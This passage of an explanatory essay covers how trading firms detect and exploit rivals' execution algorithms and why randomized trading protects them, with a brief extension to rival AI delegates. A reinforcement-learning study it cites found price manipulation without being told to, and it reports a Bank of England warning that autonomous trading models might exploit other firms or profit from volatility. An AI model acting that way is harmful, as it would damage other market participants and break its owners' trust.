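# Reverse-engineering rival algorithms: exploitation, randomization and secrecy in trading and between AI delegates

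## Large orders, trading algorithms and three ways of being unpredictable

An execution algorithm is a computer program that carries out a large purchase or sale on a financial market. It splits the trade into small orders and sets the size, timing and venue of each. Asset managers, hedge funds and central banks use these programs because making a large trade openly is expensive.

Suppose a fund wants to buy a million shares of one company. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), described such a buyer as facing a dilemma. If the fund shows its full interest too early, the price is likely to rise before it has bought much, but if it does nothing, it doesn't get the shares. Funds usually deal with this by buying a little at a time. But a program that repeatedly buys small amounts of the same stock, often at regular intervals, leaves a pattern in the record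 of trades, and other firms run programs that search for such patterns and profit from them.

### What a large order does to the price

Electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of traders' offers to buy or sell, with prices and quantities. A trader can add to the book with a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a stated price, or take from it with a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) put the quantity on offer at the best price at only about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading for the most liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. If 20 million shares of the fund's chosen company change hands in a day, about 2,000 are on offer at the best price at any moment, and the fund wants 500 times that many.

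Traders use the term price impact for the movement in price that a trade itself causes, against the trader. Across many markets it follows a regularity that researchers call the square-root law:

impact ≈ c × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V the volume that trades in a day, σ the stock's daily volatility (roughly, how far its price moves on an ordinary day) and c a constant near 1. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, checked the law against all accounts and all liquid stocks on the Tokyo exchange over eight years. The exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data, and a small bias in the method explains the difference from one half. The average value of c was 0.842.

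With a daily volatility of 2%, the fund's million shares push the price up by 0.842 × 2% × √0.05, or about 0.38%, which is 19 cents on a $50 share. The fund pays less than the full 19 cents extra on its early purchases. If the price climbs along the same curve while the fund buys at a steady pace, the average extra cost per share is two-thirds of the 19 cents, or roughly $125,000 on the whole $50 million order. An order twice as large would move the price by 0.53%.

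These figures already assume that the fund splits its order. In a simulated market, *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) traces the law to the combination of large orders arriving in pieces and high-frequency traders refilling the order book between pieces. High-frequency traders (HFTs) are firms that trade by computer within milliseconds and hold positions only briefly.

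There is good evidence that much of a large order's price impact occurs even when nobody detects the order. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the identities of the traders in the Tokyo data to create imaginary large orders from trades by unrelated people. These orders moved prices by the same square-root rule as the real ones. Inference may still play a part, since a dealer who cannot tell one buyer from another may raise prices after any run of buying. Still, the result suggests that the fund would pay much of its $125,000 even if nobody were hunting for it, and that anyone who wants to know the cost of detection has to measure it separately.

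### How the programs split and hide

Traders call the fund's million shares the parent order and the pieces child orders. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the standard schedules for sending the pieces in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020). A time-weighted average price (TWAP) algorithm spreads the parent order evenly over a chosen period. To sell $60 million for yen in an hour, it sends about $1 million a minute. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm trades more in the hours when the market is usually busier. For the major currencies, those are the hours when the Asian and European trading days overlap and, later, when the European and American ones do.

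BIS treats speed as the main trade-off. A fast schedule moves the price more, while a slow one exposes the owner to the market's ordinary swings for longer. The Tokyo results don't quite fit this advice, because the average impact there hardly depends on how long the order takes, as long as the order is a modest share of the trading.

Funds guard their records, so outsiders rarely see how finely large orders are split. For *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) obtained one large broker's records of 2.3 million parent orders, which 961 institutions sent to four standard algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The algorithms split these into more than 300 million child orders. The average parent order was worth $287,000, took 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, of which only 38 led to a trade. Child orders that did not trade still cost the fund money. Within ten seconds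 of a child order that joined the queue without meeting the other side's price, quotes had moved against the fund by an average of 0.84 hundredths of a percent, compared with 2.03 for an order that did meet that price. Beason and Wahal describe the whole purpose of a trading algorithm as trading while adding enough noise that the child orders do not fully reveal the parent.

A fund can also trade away from the public order book, in dark pools, which do not display their best-priced orders to the market at large. The SEC counted about 32 dark pools in late 2009, handling 7.9% of American share volume. More recently, FX Algo News (2026) reports that the French bank BNP Paribas has moved its currency algorithms away from openly displayed markets and toward dark orders to limit what the orders reveal.

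The fund fears order anticipation, which is inferring that another trader is about to buy or sell and trading on that inference. Many HFTs don't do this and instead make money by standing ready to trade with anyone, which helps the fund. The SEC also distinguished order anticipation from misconduct such as front running, where someone abuses a duty to a client or misappropriates the client's order information. An order anticipator uses public data or small probing orders, without breaching anyone's confidence.

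### What there is to find

Outsiders can learn quite a lot about order splitting from the direction of trades. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, sorted traders on the Tokyo exchange into splitters, who break large orders into smaller child orders, and traders who bought and sold in no particular order. Typically a quarter of traders were splitters, and they sent about 80% of all market orders. A splitter's child orders all point the same way, so one purchase makes another more likely, and the effect fades very slowly. Sato and Kanazawa could estimate how many splitters were active in a stock from the public sequence of buys and sells alone, though their estimates ran low.

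*The long memory of the efficient market* found that the direction of the next order can be predicted correctly with a probability often as high as 75%. It found that prices are not predictable in the same way, because the supply of shares on the other side adjusts as the buying goes on. A rival therefore can't profit just from knowing that somebody is buying, and would find it much more useful to know how much buying is still to come.

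The timing of trades can also reveal algorithms. Kim and Hansen (2026), in *The Quarter-Hour Effect*, examined six cryptocurrency contracts on the Binance exchange. The first ten seconds of each quarter-hour held 26% more trades and 32% more dollar volume than the first ten seconds of an ordinary minute. Trades in round sizes, a human habit, became rarer in those seconds. This suggests that programs were responsible, although Kim and Hansen grant that large institutional orders or forced sales could have a similar effect. Muravyev and Picard (2022), in *Does trade clustering reduce trading costs?*, found spikes in trading at intervals of exactly one second. They think the likely cause is programs that run in loops with round start times.

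In the Tokyo data, the average wait between child orders rises from 25 seconds for the smallest parent orders to 150 seconds for those equal to 1% of the day's volume. Maitrier and colleagues attribute this partly to traders' fear of detection. According to BIS, current TWAP algorithms typically randomize the timing of their child orders, also to avoid detection.

### Why a coin toss can protect a player

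Matching pennies, a simple game, shows the value of randomness. A hider puts a coin under the left or right hand, and a guesser names a hand. The hider pays the guesser 1 if the guess is right and receives 1 if it is wrong. Suppose the hider picks Left 70% of the time and the guesser, knowing this, always says Left. The hider wins 1 in 30% of rounds and loses 1 in 70%, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 a round. If the hider instead picks each hand at random half the time, either guess is right half the time, so the hider's average is zero however much the guesser knows about the hider's habits.

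A rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. Its exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows the rule can gain than they would in equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy. In matching pennies, equilibrium play gives zero, so the 70% rule has an exploitability of 0.4 and the 50% rule has none.

A hider needs an unpredictable order as well as the right proportions. One who strictly alternates between Left and Right picks Left half the time, but loses every round once the guesser notices the pattern. A trading program that buys at the start of every minute has much the same weakness.

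The fund cannot copy the hider completely. It needs the shares, so its child orders have to be purchases, and randomizing cannot hide that forever. But it can randomize the timing and size of each order.

### Secret resources, secret rules and random choices

A trader can therefore be "unpredictable" in quite different ways. It may have secret resources, meaning that others do not know how much it holds or intends to trade. For the fund, the secret is how many of the million shares it has yet to buy. Matching pennies has no equivalent, since both players know everything at stake.

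Being unpredictable may mean following a secret rule. Others may not know, for example, whether a fund uses TWAP or VWAP, over which hours it trades, or at what price it stops. But a rule that a player uses often is hard to keep secret. The guesser soon works out that the hider picks Left 70% of the time. In 100 rounds the hider will pick Left about 70 times, and a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 70 times or more only about once in 25,000 attempts.

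Being unpredictable may also mean that the trader chooses at random, under a rule that may be public. Nobody, including the trader, knows the outcome in advance. A hider who chooses by tossing a fair coin can tell the guesser about this method and lose nothing, as long as the result of each toss stays hidden until the guess.

A party can be unpredictable in any one of these ways without the others. BIS has published how a TWAP algorithm works, including its random timing, but this does not make the size of any user's order easier to find. Random timing hides the second at which the next child order will arrive but does little to hide a buyer who is active all day. A party can also be open about nearly everything and leave the details to chance. For example, a state could declare how many missile submarines it has and what would lead it to fire, but choose their patrol routes at random.

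### From trading programs to AI delegates

An execution algorithm does one narrow job for its owner. An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates, trades or otherwise acts for one party and faithfully pursues that party's aims. "Faithfully" sets aside the worry that a system might pursue aims of its own, leaving the problems that rivals could cause each other even if all their systems worked as intended.

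Markets suggest one form this trouble might take. Rivals would study each other's delegates much as trading firms study execution algorithms. A delegate whose moves a rival could predict would get worse bargains, so its owner would have a reason to make it harder to predict. Among traders the immediate stake is money, but between states more may be at risk, because unpredictability could weaken deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the rival expect to lose more than it gains. On a common view, deterrence is reliable only when each side knows something of the other's strength and intentions.

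If trading firms exploit predictable algorithms in markets, similar pressure may make the AI delegates of rival powers harder to read. Whether that would make their rivalry more dangerous depends largely on how the delegates become unpredictable. If they randomize their choices under a published rule, a rival could still judge their owners' strength and intentions almost as well as before, but not if they conceal what their owners hold or what would make them fight.

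## How trading firms detect and exploit rivals' algorithms

In its 2010 review of the American stock market, the SEC described order anticipation. A trading firm works out that a large buyer is active, buys shares before the rest of the order arrives, waits for the price to rise and then sells, perhaps to the large buyer. If the large trader is selling, the firm sells first and buys back later.

Suppose a firm notices that a fund has just started buying a million shares at about $50. The firm buys 10,000 shares at $50.02. The fund's purchases push the price up to $50.19, and the firm sells its shares to the fund for a $1,700 profit. If bad news lowers the price instead, the fund probably still wants shares, so the firm can sell to it and limit the loss. The SEC compared the fund's demand to a free option because the firm pays nothing for this protection.

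The SEC's definition covers firms that find the large trader by permissible means, such as software that recognizes patterns in public data, or orders that "ping" trading venues to see who is trading there. It excludes front running and other misconduct, but the fund may lose just as much to such a firm as to a dishonest broker.

The SEC also distinguished order anticipation from an ordinary search for someone to trade with. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares would gain by finding a fund that wants to buy a million, and so would the buyer. An order anticipator hardly cares whether it finds a buyer or a seller. It starts by trading in the same direction as the large trader, who then has to compete with it. The SEC asked, but did not answer, whether faster computers had made this more common or whether it had become harder to profit from now that so many firms had such computers.

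### Patterns in the public record

Regular child orders are the easiest to find. Say the fund spreads its million shares evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, buying about 1,282 shares every 30 seconds. A rival's software can search the record of trades for purchases that repeat at the same size and interval, and after an hour it has 120 examples. If the rival guesses that the program will run until the market closes, it can multiply 1,282 by the 660 purchases still to come and estimate that the fund wants another 846,000 shares. Researchers call this kind of order anticipation back-running. The trader learns from the part of a large order already executed and trades in the same direction as the rest.

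The estimate depends heavily on the finishing time, which the rival can't see. If the fund plans to stop at noon, after two and a half hours, only about 231,000 shares remain. The rival also has to pick out the fund's trades from everyone else's.

Jafree, Jain and Firoozye warn in *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) that faster traders can detect and exploit TWAP, VWAP and percentage-of-volume algorithms. A percentage-of-volume algorithm keeps its trades at a constant share of the market's. It has no fixed timetable, but a rival can look for purchases that rise and fall with other people's trading.

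### Pinging hidden orders

Traders can hide orders in dark pools, and exchanges also let them conceal part or all of an order. A firm can search either kind of venue by pinging, which means sending small orders to find out whether a large hidden order is present.

To test for a hidden buyer, the firm might offer 100 shares for sale in a dark pool. If no buyer is there, the offer doesn't trade, and the firm cancels it at little loss. If the offer trades at once, the firm has found a buyer, though perhaps only a small one, so it keeps offering 100 shares at a time. A buyer who accepts ten such offers in a row probably wants many more shares. The firm then buys shares on the public exchanges, which pushes the price up, and sells to the hidden buyer at the higher price.

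Large buyers can't easily ignore these probes, because the probes look like ordinary trades. In 2009, according to the SEC, more than 90% of dark-pool volume passed through pools that mainly matched small orders. Trades there were similar in size to those on public markets, which averaged fewer than 300 shares. An offer of 100 shares could come from a prober or from another fund's execution algorithm, and a buyer that rejects it gives up shares it needs. A 100-share probe would stand out in the few dark pools that specialize in matching large buyers with large sellers, where the average trade can be as large as 50,000 shares.

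### Probing the market's response

Firms can also use small orders to learn how easily a price will move. In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) studied this in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade electronically in Chicago. As in the Tokyo data, one purchase in the E-mini market makes another more likely, so traders hardly need to search for order flow.

But so many contracts are on offer that only 1–3% of the orders that trade immediately do so at a price different from the last one. A firm that bought every time it expected more buying would pay its trading costs each time and usually see no rise. Whether the coming purchases will move the price depends on what sellers do after somebody buys. Sometimes they replace the offers that have gone, and sometimes they withdraw others too. The firm can't tell from the order book which they will do, but it can find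 out by buying one contract and watching how they respond.

In Clark-Joseph's model, sellers are inclined to withdraw with probability u. With probability v, a wave of buying or selling is coming, and the firm will be able to foresee its direction. The price moves only if both are true, and then by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows. The firm can trade up to N contracts, and each costs it α ticks in fees and in the gap between buying and selling prices.

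Without a probe, the firm sees the wave coming but doesn't know what the sellers will do. Each contract gains one tick with probability u and costs α, so if u is less than α the firm does better to stay out. A probe of one contract costs α, because the firm doesn't yet know which way the price will go and expects no gain on the contract itself. In return, it can save its large order for the cases where the price is going to move, and earn 1 − α on each contract. Probing pays when

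u × v × N × (1 − α) > α

If u = 0.2, v = 0.5, N = 50 and α = 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 × 0.4 = 2.0 ticks, against a cost of 0.6. An E-mini tick was worth $12.50, so the average probe earns $17.50 after its cost. One probe in ten leads to a profit of 20 ticks, and the rest lead to nothing. The firm has to be able to trade on a large scale, because with these numbers a firm that could buy only 15 contracts would just break even.

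### Why the prober learns more than the onlookers

Everyone in the market can see a small purchase and what sellers do next, but a firm may still pay to make the purchase itself because onlookers can't easily tell whether a purchase caused sellers to withdraw their offers. If good news arrives, for example, one trader may buy while others cancel their offers to sell, and the purchase will seem to have caused cancellations that were actually due to the news.

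Clark-Joseph compares the onlooker to a pedestrian who sees a traffic light turn green just as a car arrives. A sensor may have detected the car, or the light may run on a timer and earlier lights may have caused the car to arrive just as this one changed. A driver who has just pulled out of a parking space knows that no earlier light determined when she arrived, so she learns more from the green light than the pedestrian does.

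The model puts a number on this advantage. Suppose that news lies behind a fraction ρ of other people's purchases, and that after those purchases sellers always withdraw. An onlooker who sees sellers withdraw should put the probability that they are in a withdrawing mood at

u ÷ (u + ρ × (1 − u))

With u = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is one in three. The onlooker needs a probability of at least 0.6 to cover the trading cost, so it should stay out. It should trade only if news prompts fewer than one purchase in six. The prober knows that news did not prompt its own order, so it can trade with confidence. Because the E-mini market is anonymous, nobody else can tell which small orders were probes.

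### Eight firms that lost money on purpose

Clark-Joseph tested the model with confidential records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. The records identify the account behind every order over 32 trading days in September, October and early November 2010. He classed 30 accounts as HFTs. They were fewer than 0.1% of the accounts but took part in 46.7% of the trading, and together they made about $1.51 million a day before fees.

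Clark-Joseph focused on aggressive orders, which trade immediately against an order already in the order book. Eight of the 30 high-frequency traders made money on these orders overall and did better than ordinary traders. On average, the price moved in their favor by $7.65 per contract, while their costs were at most $6.37.

Yet all eight lost money on their smallest aggressive orders. When they traded a single contract, the price moved in their favor by less than $4, which did not cover the cost. Single contracts made up 24% of their aggressive orders but only 0.4% of the contracts they traded aggressively. On orders of up to 20 contracts, each firm lost about $7,150 a day on average, or 7% of its profits.

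More than half of the small orders moved the firm further from a zero position, and the smallest of these also lost money. This suggests that the firm did not accept all such losses just to get rid of contracts it no longer wanted.

Clark-Joseph then tested whether each firm learned something from its own small orders that others didn't. He measured whether the offers in the book grew or shrank after a firm's latest small order, and tested whether this change helped explain the firm's earnings on its larger orders. It did, even after he controlled for the response to the latest small order from anyone. The same measure explained little or nothing more about other traders' earnings. After a promising response, the eight firms also placed orders that were 12–16% larger for the same price forecast.

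The evidence that the firms learned from their own orders is much stronger than the evidence on how much they earned from it. The extra earnings that Clark-Joseph could trace directly to the probes came to less than a cent per contract. They covered a third of the losses on single-contract orders, and only 4–11% of the losses when he counted larger orders as probes too. These figures leave out bad trades that the probes helped a firm avoid, so he also simulated a simple trading strategy with and without the information. In the simulation, the gains exceeded the cost of probing by about 15%, or by more than a third if the strategy traded only after the strongest responses. But the simulated trader could see the probes of all eight firms, which no real firm could do.

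### Two day traders and the Timber Hill program

Two day traders in Oslo used home computers to work out how a single program would respond, whereas the Chicago firms had learned how a whole market would respond. TradeWinds identified the traders as Peder Veiby, who was paying for his business studies, and Svend Egil Larsen, a professional day trader. They did not know each other and made the discovery separately.

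The judgment of Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, describes the program, which belonged to Timber Hill, a firm specializing in automated trading. In a few thinly traded shares, the program offered all day to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and Timber Hill earned the difference. The program raised both prices after every sale and lowered them after every purchase. Human dealers do much the same, since a buyer may know something they don't, but the program applied the same rule however few shares were traded. Larsen told a newspaper that this was fairly obvious, and Information Age quoted him as saying, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

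To illustrate the trick with invented figures, suppose the program buys at 98 kroner, sells at 100, and raises both prices by 1 krone after each sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100. He then buys 10 shares at each of 101, 102, 103 and 104, which raises the program's buying price to 103. If he could sell all 1,000 shares back at that price, he would make 3,000 kroner on them. In practice the program lowered its prices as the shares came back, so the last ones sold for less than the first. The two men also ran the trick in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

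Veiby and Larsen had to complete each series of trades within minutes, before another trader could interfere, and the method worked only because few others traded these shares. They sometimes lost money, but between November 2007 and March 2008, Veiby made 243,000 kroner from 42 episodes and Larsen made 156,442 kroner from 30, before brokers' fees. Their trades repeatedly set off alarms at the Oslo exchange, which halted trading in one of the shares on one day in March 2008.

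Veiby and Larsen went beyond order anticipation because they moved the price themselves instead of waiting for a large order to move it. In 2010 the SEC used a separate term, momentum ignition, for trades meant to start a rapid price movement, for example by provoking other traders' algorithms into buying.

The Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated a total of 270,000 kroner (about $47,000). An appeal court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

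The majority and the dissenters agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, acquitted the men with some doubt. She thought the wording reached further than the legislature had intended. She gave the example of an investor who conceals a large order by buying in small pieces, which also misleads the market about demand but which nobody wants to punish. On this reading, the wording covers both ordinary execution algorithms and the trick played on Timber Hill, although the legislature did not mean to prohibit either.

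Webster also noted that the two men had traded openly and told no lies, that market professionals generally accepted what they did, and that it had little potential to harm anyone else. Timber Hill had since corrected the program, which made the market more efficient. A firm might decide that losing money to such traders is cheaper than writing a better program. The judge was also uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a preprogrammed pattern.

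Judge Tønder, dissenting, replied that the men had created false prices only for profit and should have reported the flaw to the regulator. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader, because a person who traded like this would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program repeated the same mistake for months because those responsible for it had not noticed.

### Finding weaknesses by trial and error

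Larsen and Veiby had to spot the flaw themselves. Reinforcement learning could automate the search. In this training method, software tries different actions, receives a reward such as trading profit, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a simulated market with a weakness much like Timber Hill's. A trade of ten units moved the price only 26% further than a trade of one. A trader could therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell in a few large trades, which pushed it down less. The software had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price.

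The software found profitable manipulations without any description of how the market worked. When prices were moderately volatile, it did better than a conventional method that started with the correct equations and estimated their parameters from the same amount of data. The conventional method did better in calm markets, and neither was profitable in very volatile ones. Nobody had instructed the software to manipulate prices, but Tsaknaki and colleagues had built a market in which manipulation was profitable. Their result does not establish how often real markets offer such an opportunity.

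Jafree and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a market maker, a program that continually offers to buy and sell, in a simulated order book where each event makes further events more likely. The market maker then faced an order executed by a TWAP algorithm. An "unaware" version received only the order book and its own holdings as input. A "fully aware" version also received a signal showing that a TWAP order was present and whether it was buying or selling.

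They judged the market maker by its Sharpe ratio, which compares average profit with how much the profit varies. The unaware version scored 129 when trading alone. Against a TWAP order that made up about 5% of trading, it scored 59 when the order was buying and 4 when it was selling. Against one that traded nearly twice as much as the rest of the market put together, it lost heavily in both directions. The results for the fully aware version were lopsided, as this table of averages over 20 runs in each direction shows:

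| | TWAP order buys | TWAP order sells |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order starts | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio while the order runs | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| Cost of the order without the market maker, in hundredths of a percent | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Cost of the order with the aware market maker, in hundredths of a percent | 0.24 | 2.31 |

The cost here is how much worse the TWAP order's average price was than the price when it started. It fell for both buying and selling orders, even though the market maker made a large profit from the buying order. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker may have steadied prices by supplying shares more efficiently.

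Being detected may still harm a large trader. The market maker could only place and cancel offers at the best price, so it could not rush to buy ahead of the TWAP order. It also had no clock, so it could not predict when the next child order would come. Its success against buyers may partly reflect a general tendency to hold shares, which it showed even when the TWAP order was selling. The cost comparison was with a market that had no trained market maker, so it does not isolate the effect of knowing about the order. To do that, Jafree and colleagues would have needed to run the unaware version under the same conditions, but they had trained it for a market with far less trading.

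The experiment also did not test detection, because the aware version's input already identified large orders. Jafree and colleagues leave it to later research to train a market maker that identifies them itself.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) examined the risks of AI in finance. According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the Bank was concerned that advanced models given more autonomy might "identify and exploit weaknesses" of other trading firms, and so trigger or amplify large moves in share and bond prices. The models might also learn that extreme volatility benefits the firms they serve. The Bank was warning of a possibility and did not claim to have found a model doing this.

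### Bait for the sandwich bots

Programs that exploit other traders can be predictable too. On Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency, new transactions wait for one of many "validators" to add them to the ledger in a batch, or block. Some traders run bots that search the waiting transactions for a profitable target, so they don't need to infer that a purchase is coming. Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* explains that these "sandwich" bots buy shortly before the target's trade and sell shortly after it.

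A bot that goes after every trade that looks profitable will also go after bait. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) summarizes the American indictment of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who allegedly set up 16 validators and identified three traders who ran such bots. The brothers allegedly sent bait transactions to learn how the bots traded, then in April 2023 lured them to a block that one of the brothers' own validators was about to add.

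According to the indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, the brothers proposed at least eight transactions that they knew the bots would try to sandwich. The bots spent about $25 million on cryptocurrencies that few people trade, intending to resell them moments later. But a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use, let the brothers open the block early. They replaced the bait with sales of their own, so the bots' money went to them, all within 12 seconds.

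The bots' owners lost $25 million because the bots were predictable and the brothers had a bug to exploit. Without the bug, the bots would have sandwiched the bait as usual, and the brothers would have lost money. The bug would have been much less useful if the brothers hadn't known in advance what the bots would buy.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. Their trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them, ruling that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports her observation that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The Oslo market did have such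 rules, and the Norwegian majority had to work around their wording. In *Code is Law*, Toon (2026) writes that Clarke expressly did not decide whether the brothers had acted rightly or had broken laws they were not charged under.

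## The case for hiding: random and concealed trading

Timber Hill could correct its program once it noticed the losses. An investor who researches companies well has a problem that is harder to correct. If she buys more shares the more underpriced she thinks they are, she makes money, but anyone who learns how much she bought can work out what she thinks they are worth.

In economists' earliest model of this problem, nobody ever sees the investor's order, so she has no reason to act at random. In models where others can see the order afterwards, she often has to randomize it.

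### A market that hides the insider

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) modeled a market with three kinds of trader. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value. They break even on average, so the insider's gains come from the noise traders.

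With a single round of trading, the equilibrium is

insider's order = (σu ÷ σv) × (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + ½ × (σv ÷ σu) × (sum of all orders)

Here p₀ is the starting price, v is the share's true value, σv is the standard deviation of that value, and σu is the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order. If σv is $1 and σu is 100,000 shares, the insider buys 100,000 shares for each dollar by which the share is underpriced, and every 100,000 shares of net buying raises the price by 50 cents. If she knows that the share is worth $1 more than its starting price, she makes $50,000 on average.

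Suppose she tossed a coin instead and bought either 50,000 or 150,000 shares. She would make $37,500 on average either way, because the smaller order is too small and the larger one pushes the price too high. The coin toss costs her $12,500 with no benefit, because the market makers already can't tell her order from the noise traders'. Kyle calls this cover camouflage. Twice as much noise trading would double her profits.

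The cover is only partial, because the price reflects half of the insider's information after even a single round of trading. Over many rounds, she reveals it gradually, still without randomizing.

### When the insider has to report her trades

Regulators require company insiders to disclose their trades after making them. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to Kyle's model, so noise traders' orders hide the insider's trades only until the insider reports them.

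Suppose there are two rounds of trading, and everyone believes that the insider buys exactly 100,000 shares for each dollar of underpricing. When she reports buying 100,000 shares, the market makers conclude that the share is worth $1 more and raise the price by that amount. They think they now know the share's true value, so they stop adjusting the price to new orders and will fill an order of any size. If the insider followed the rule, she has nothing left to earn in the second round. But she could instead buy 100,000 shares that she knows are worth no more than their starting price, wait for the price to rise by $1 after her report, and then sell as many as she likes. The belief in the rule can't last, because it makes breaking the rule so profitable.

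In equilibrium the insider adds a random amount to her order, so the report reveals only part of what she knows, and the market makers keep adjusting the price in the second round. Sometimes the random amount outweighs her information, and she sells shares she thinks are too cheap. Huddart and his coauthors call this dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. Their insider earns less than Kyle's, and the price approaches the true value sooner.

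In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues extended both models to an insider who keeps receiving new information. Their theorem also shows how much noise she needs if she knows everything at the start. With two disclosed orders, deliberate noise makes up half the variance of the first. With ten, it makes up nine-tenths of the variance of the first order and half the variance of the ninth. The last order contains no deliberate noise because she has no later profits to protect.

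An insider who expects a lot of new information later doesn't randomize. She has less reason to save what she knows now, so she uses it up.

Yan and colleagues also considered an insider who announces in advance how much noise she will add and has to stick to it. Being able to commit this way doesn't change her profit if the market sees her past trades perfectly, and can raise it if the market sees them imperfectly. Like the hider in matching pennies, she can therefore benefit from randomness without keeping her rule secret, as long as she hides the outcome of each random draw and what she knows about the share.

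### Rivals with a blurred view

Unlike company insiders, most funds don't have to report each trade before they make the next one. But rivals can detect traces of a fund's trading, as pattern-seekers and probers do. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) replaces the public report with private estimates held by back-runners.

In the first period, the investor knows f, the amount by which the share's true value exceeds its starting price. She sends the order

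x = βf + z

where β is the number of shares she buys per dollar of underpricing and z is a random amount, zero on average, that has nothing to do with f. Noise traders send orders too, and the market makers set a price from the total, as in Kyle's model.

After the trade, each of J back-runners receives a signal

s = x + ε

where ε is an error, different for each of them. The back-runners have done no research on the company. They know the investor's rule, including β and how widely z varies, but not f or z.

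In the second period, the investor, the back-runners and a new set of noise traders all send orders. If back-runners think x was a large purchase, they buy too, which raises the price the investor pays for the rest of her order.

If the signals are perfect and z is always zero, the back-runners can divide x by β to learn exactly what the investor knows, and then compete with her for the remaining profit. But like the reporting insider, she would be tempted to break the rule. She could buy more than it prescribes to make the back-runners overestimate f, and then sell to them at an inflated price. Yang and Zhu show that, with perfect signals, no exact rule of this kind can be an equilibrium if the second period has at least as much noise trading as the first.

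Adding noise makes the back-runners more cautious. In equilibrium they respond just strongly enough that the investor has nothing to gain or lose by changing x. Yang and Zhu's indifference condition looks complicated, but for a single investor it can be rearranged into something simple. Apart from a small term that doesn't depend on x, her expected profit over the two periods is

(f − λ₁x) × x + (f − cx)² ÷ (4λ₂)

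Here λ₁ and λ₂ are how much one extra share raises the price in the first and second periods. The cost c is how much each share she buys in the first period raises the price she faces in the second, including the effect of the back-runners. The first term is the profit on her first order, and the second term is the most she can make on her second order.

The investor is willing to randomize only if x drops out of this expression, which happens when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and c is twice as large as either. The expression then reduces to f² ÷ (4λ), where λ is the shared value of λ₁ and λ₂, so it depends on what she knows but not on how much she buys first. Half of c comes from the lasting effect of her own purchase, and the other half comes from the back-runners, who together buy an average of one share in the second period for each share she bought in the first.

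### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from Yang and Zhu's equations and do not appear in their paper. There is one informed investor, and the J back-runners see her first order exactly. Shares are counted in units of 100,000, and noise trading has a variance of 1 in each period. As before, the share's value has a standard deviation of $1.

The variance of the first order is

X = J ÷ (J + 2)

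and the part of it that comes from her information is

b = (X + 1)² ÷ ((X + 1)² + 4)

The rest, X − b, is deliberate noise. With one back-runner, X is 1/3 and b is 4/13, so noise makes up about 8% of the variance. The table also shows average profits, and its first row gives the two-round version of Kyle's model for comparison.

| Back-runners | X | b | Noise as a share of X | Investor's profit | Back-runners' combined profit |
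|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0% | $87,800 | – |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 8% | $64,700 | $18,500 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 35% | $65,600 | $12,500 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.457 | 45% | $68,100 | $5,600 |

As the number of back-runners grows, the noise share approaches one half, the same as for an insider who must report the first of two orders. When many rivals can see an order, the effect is much the same as announcing it publicly.

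Randomizing limits the damage, but a single back-runner still costs the investor about a quarter of her profit, even when she trades as well as she can. Ten together cost her slightly less, because they compete with one another.

Against ten back-runners, her rule is to buy about 67,600 shares per dollar of underpricing and then add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 61,400 shares. Even if she knows that the share is worth $1 more than its price, her first order will be a sale about one time in seven. The next table shows why this costs her nothing, using four possible first orders when the share is underpriced by $1. All figures after the first column are averages and leave out about $300 that she makes whatever she does.

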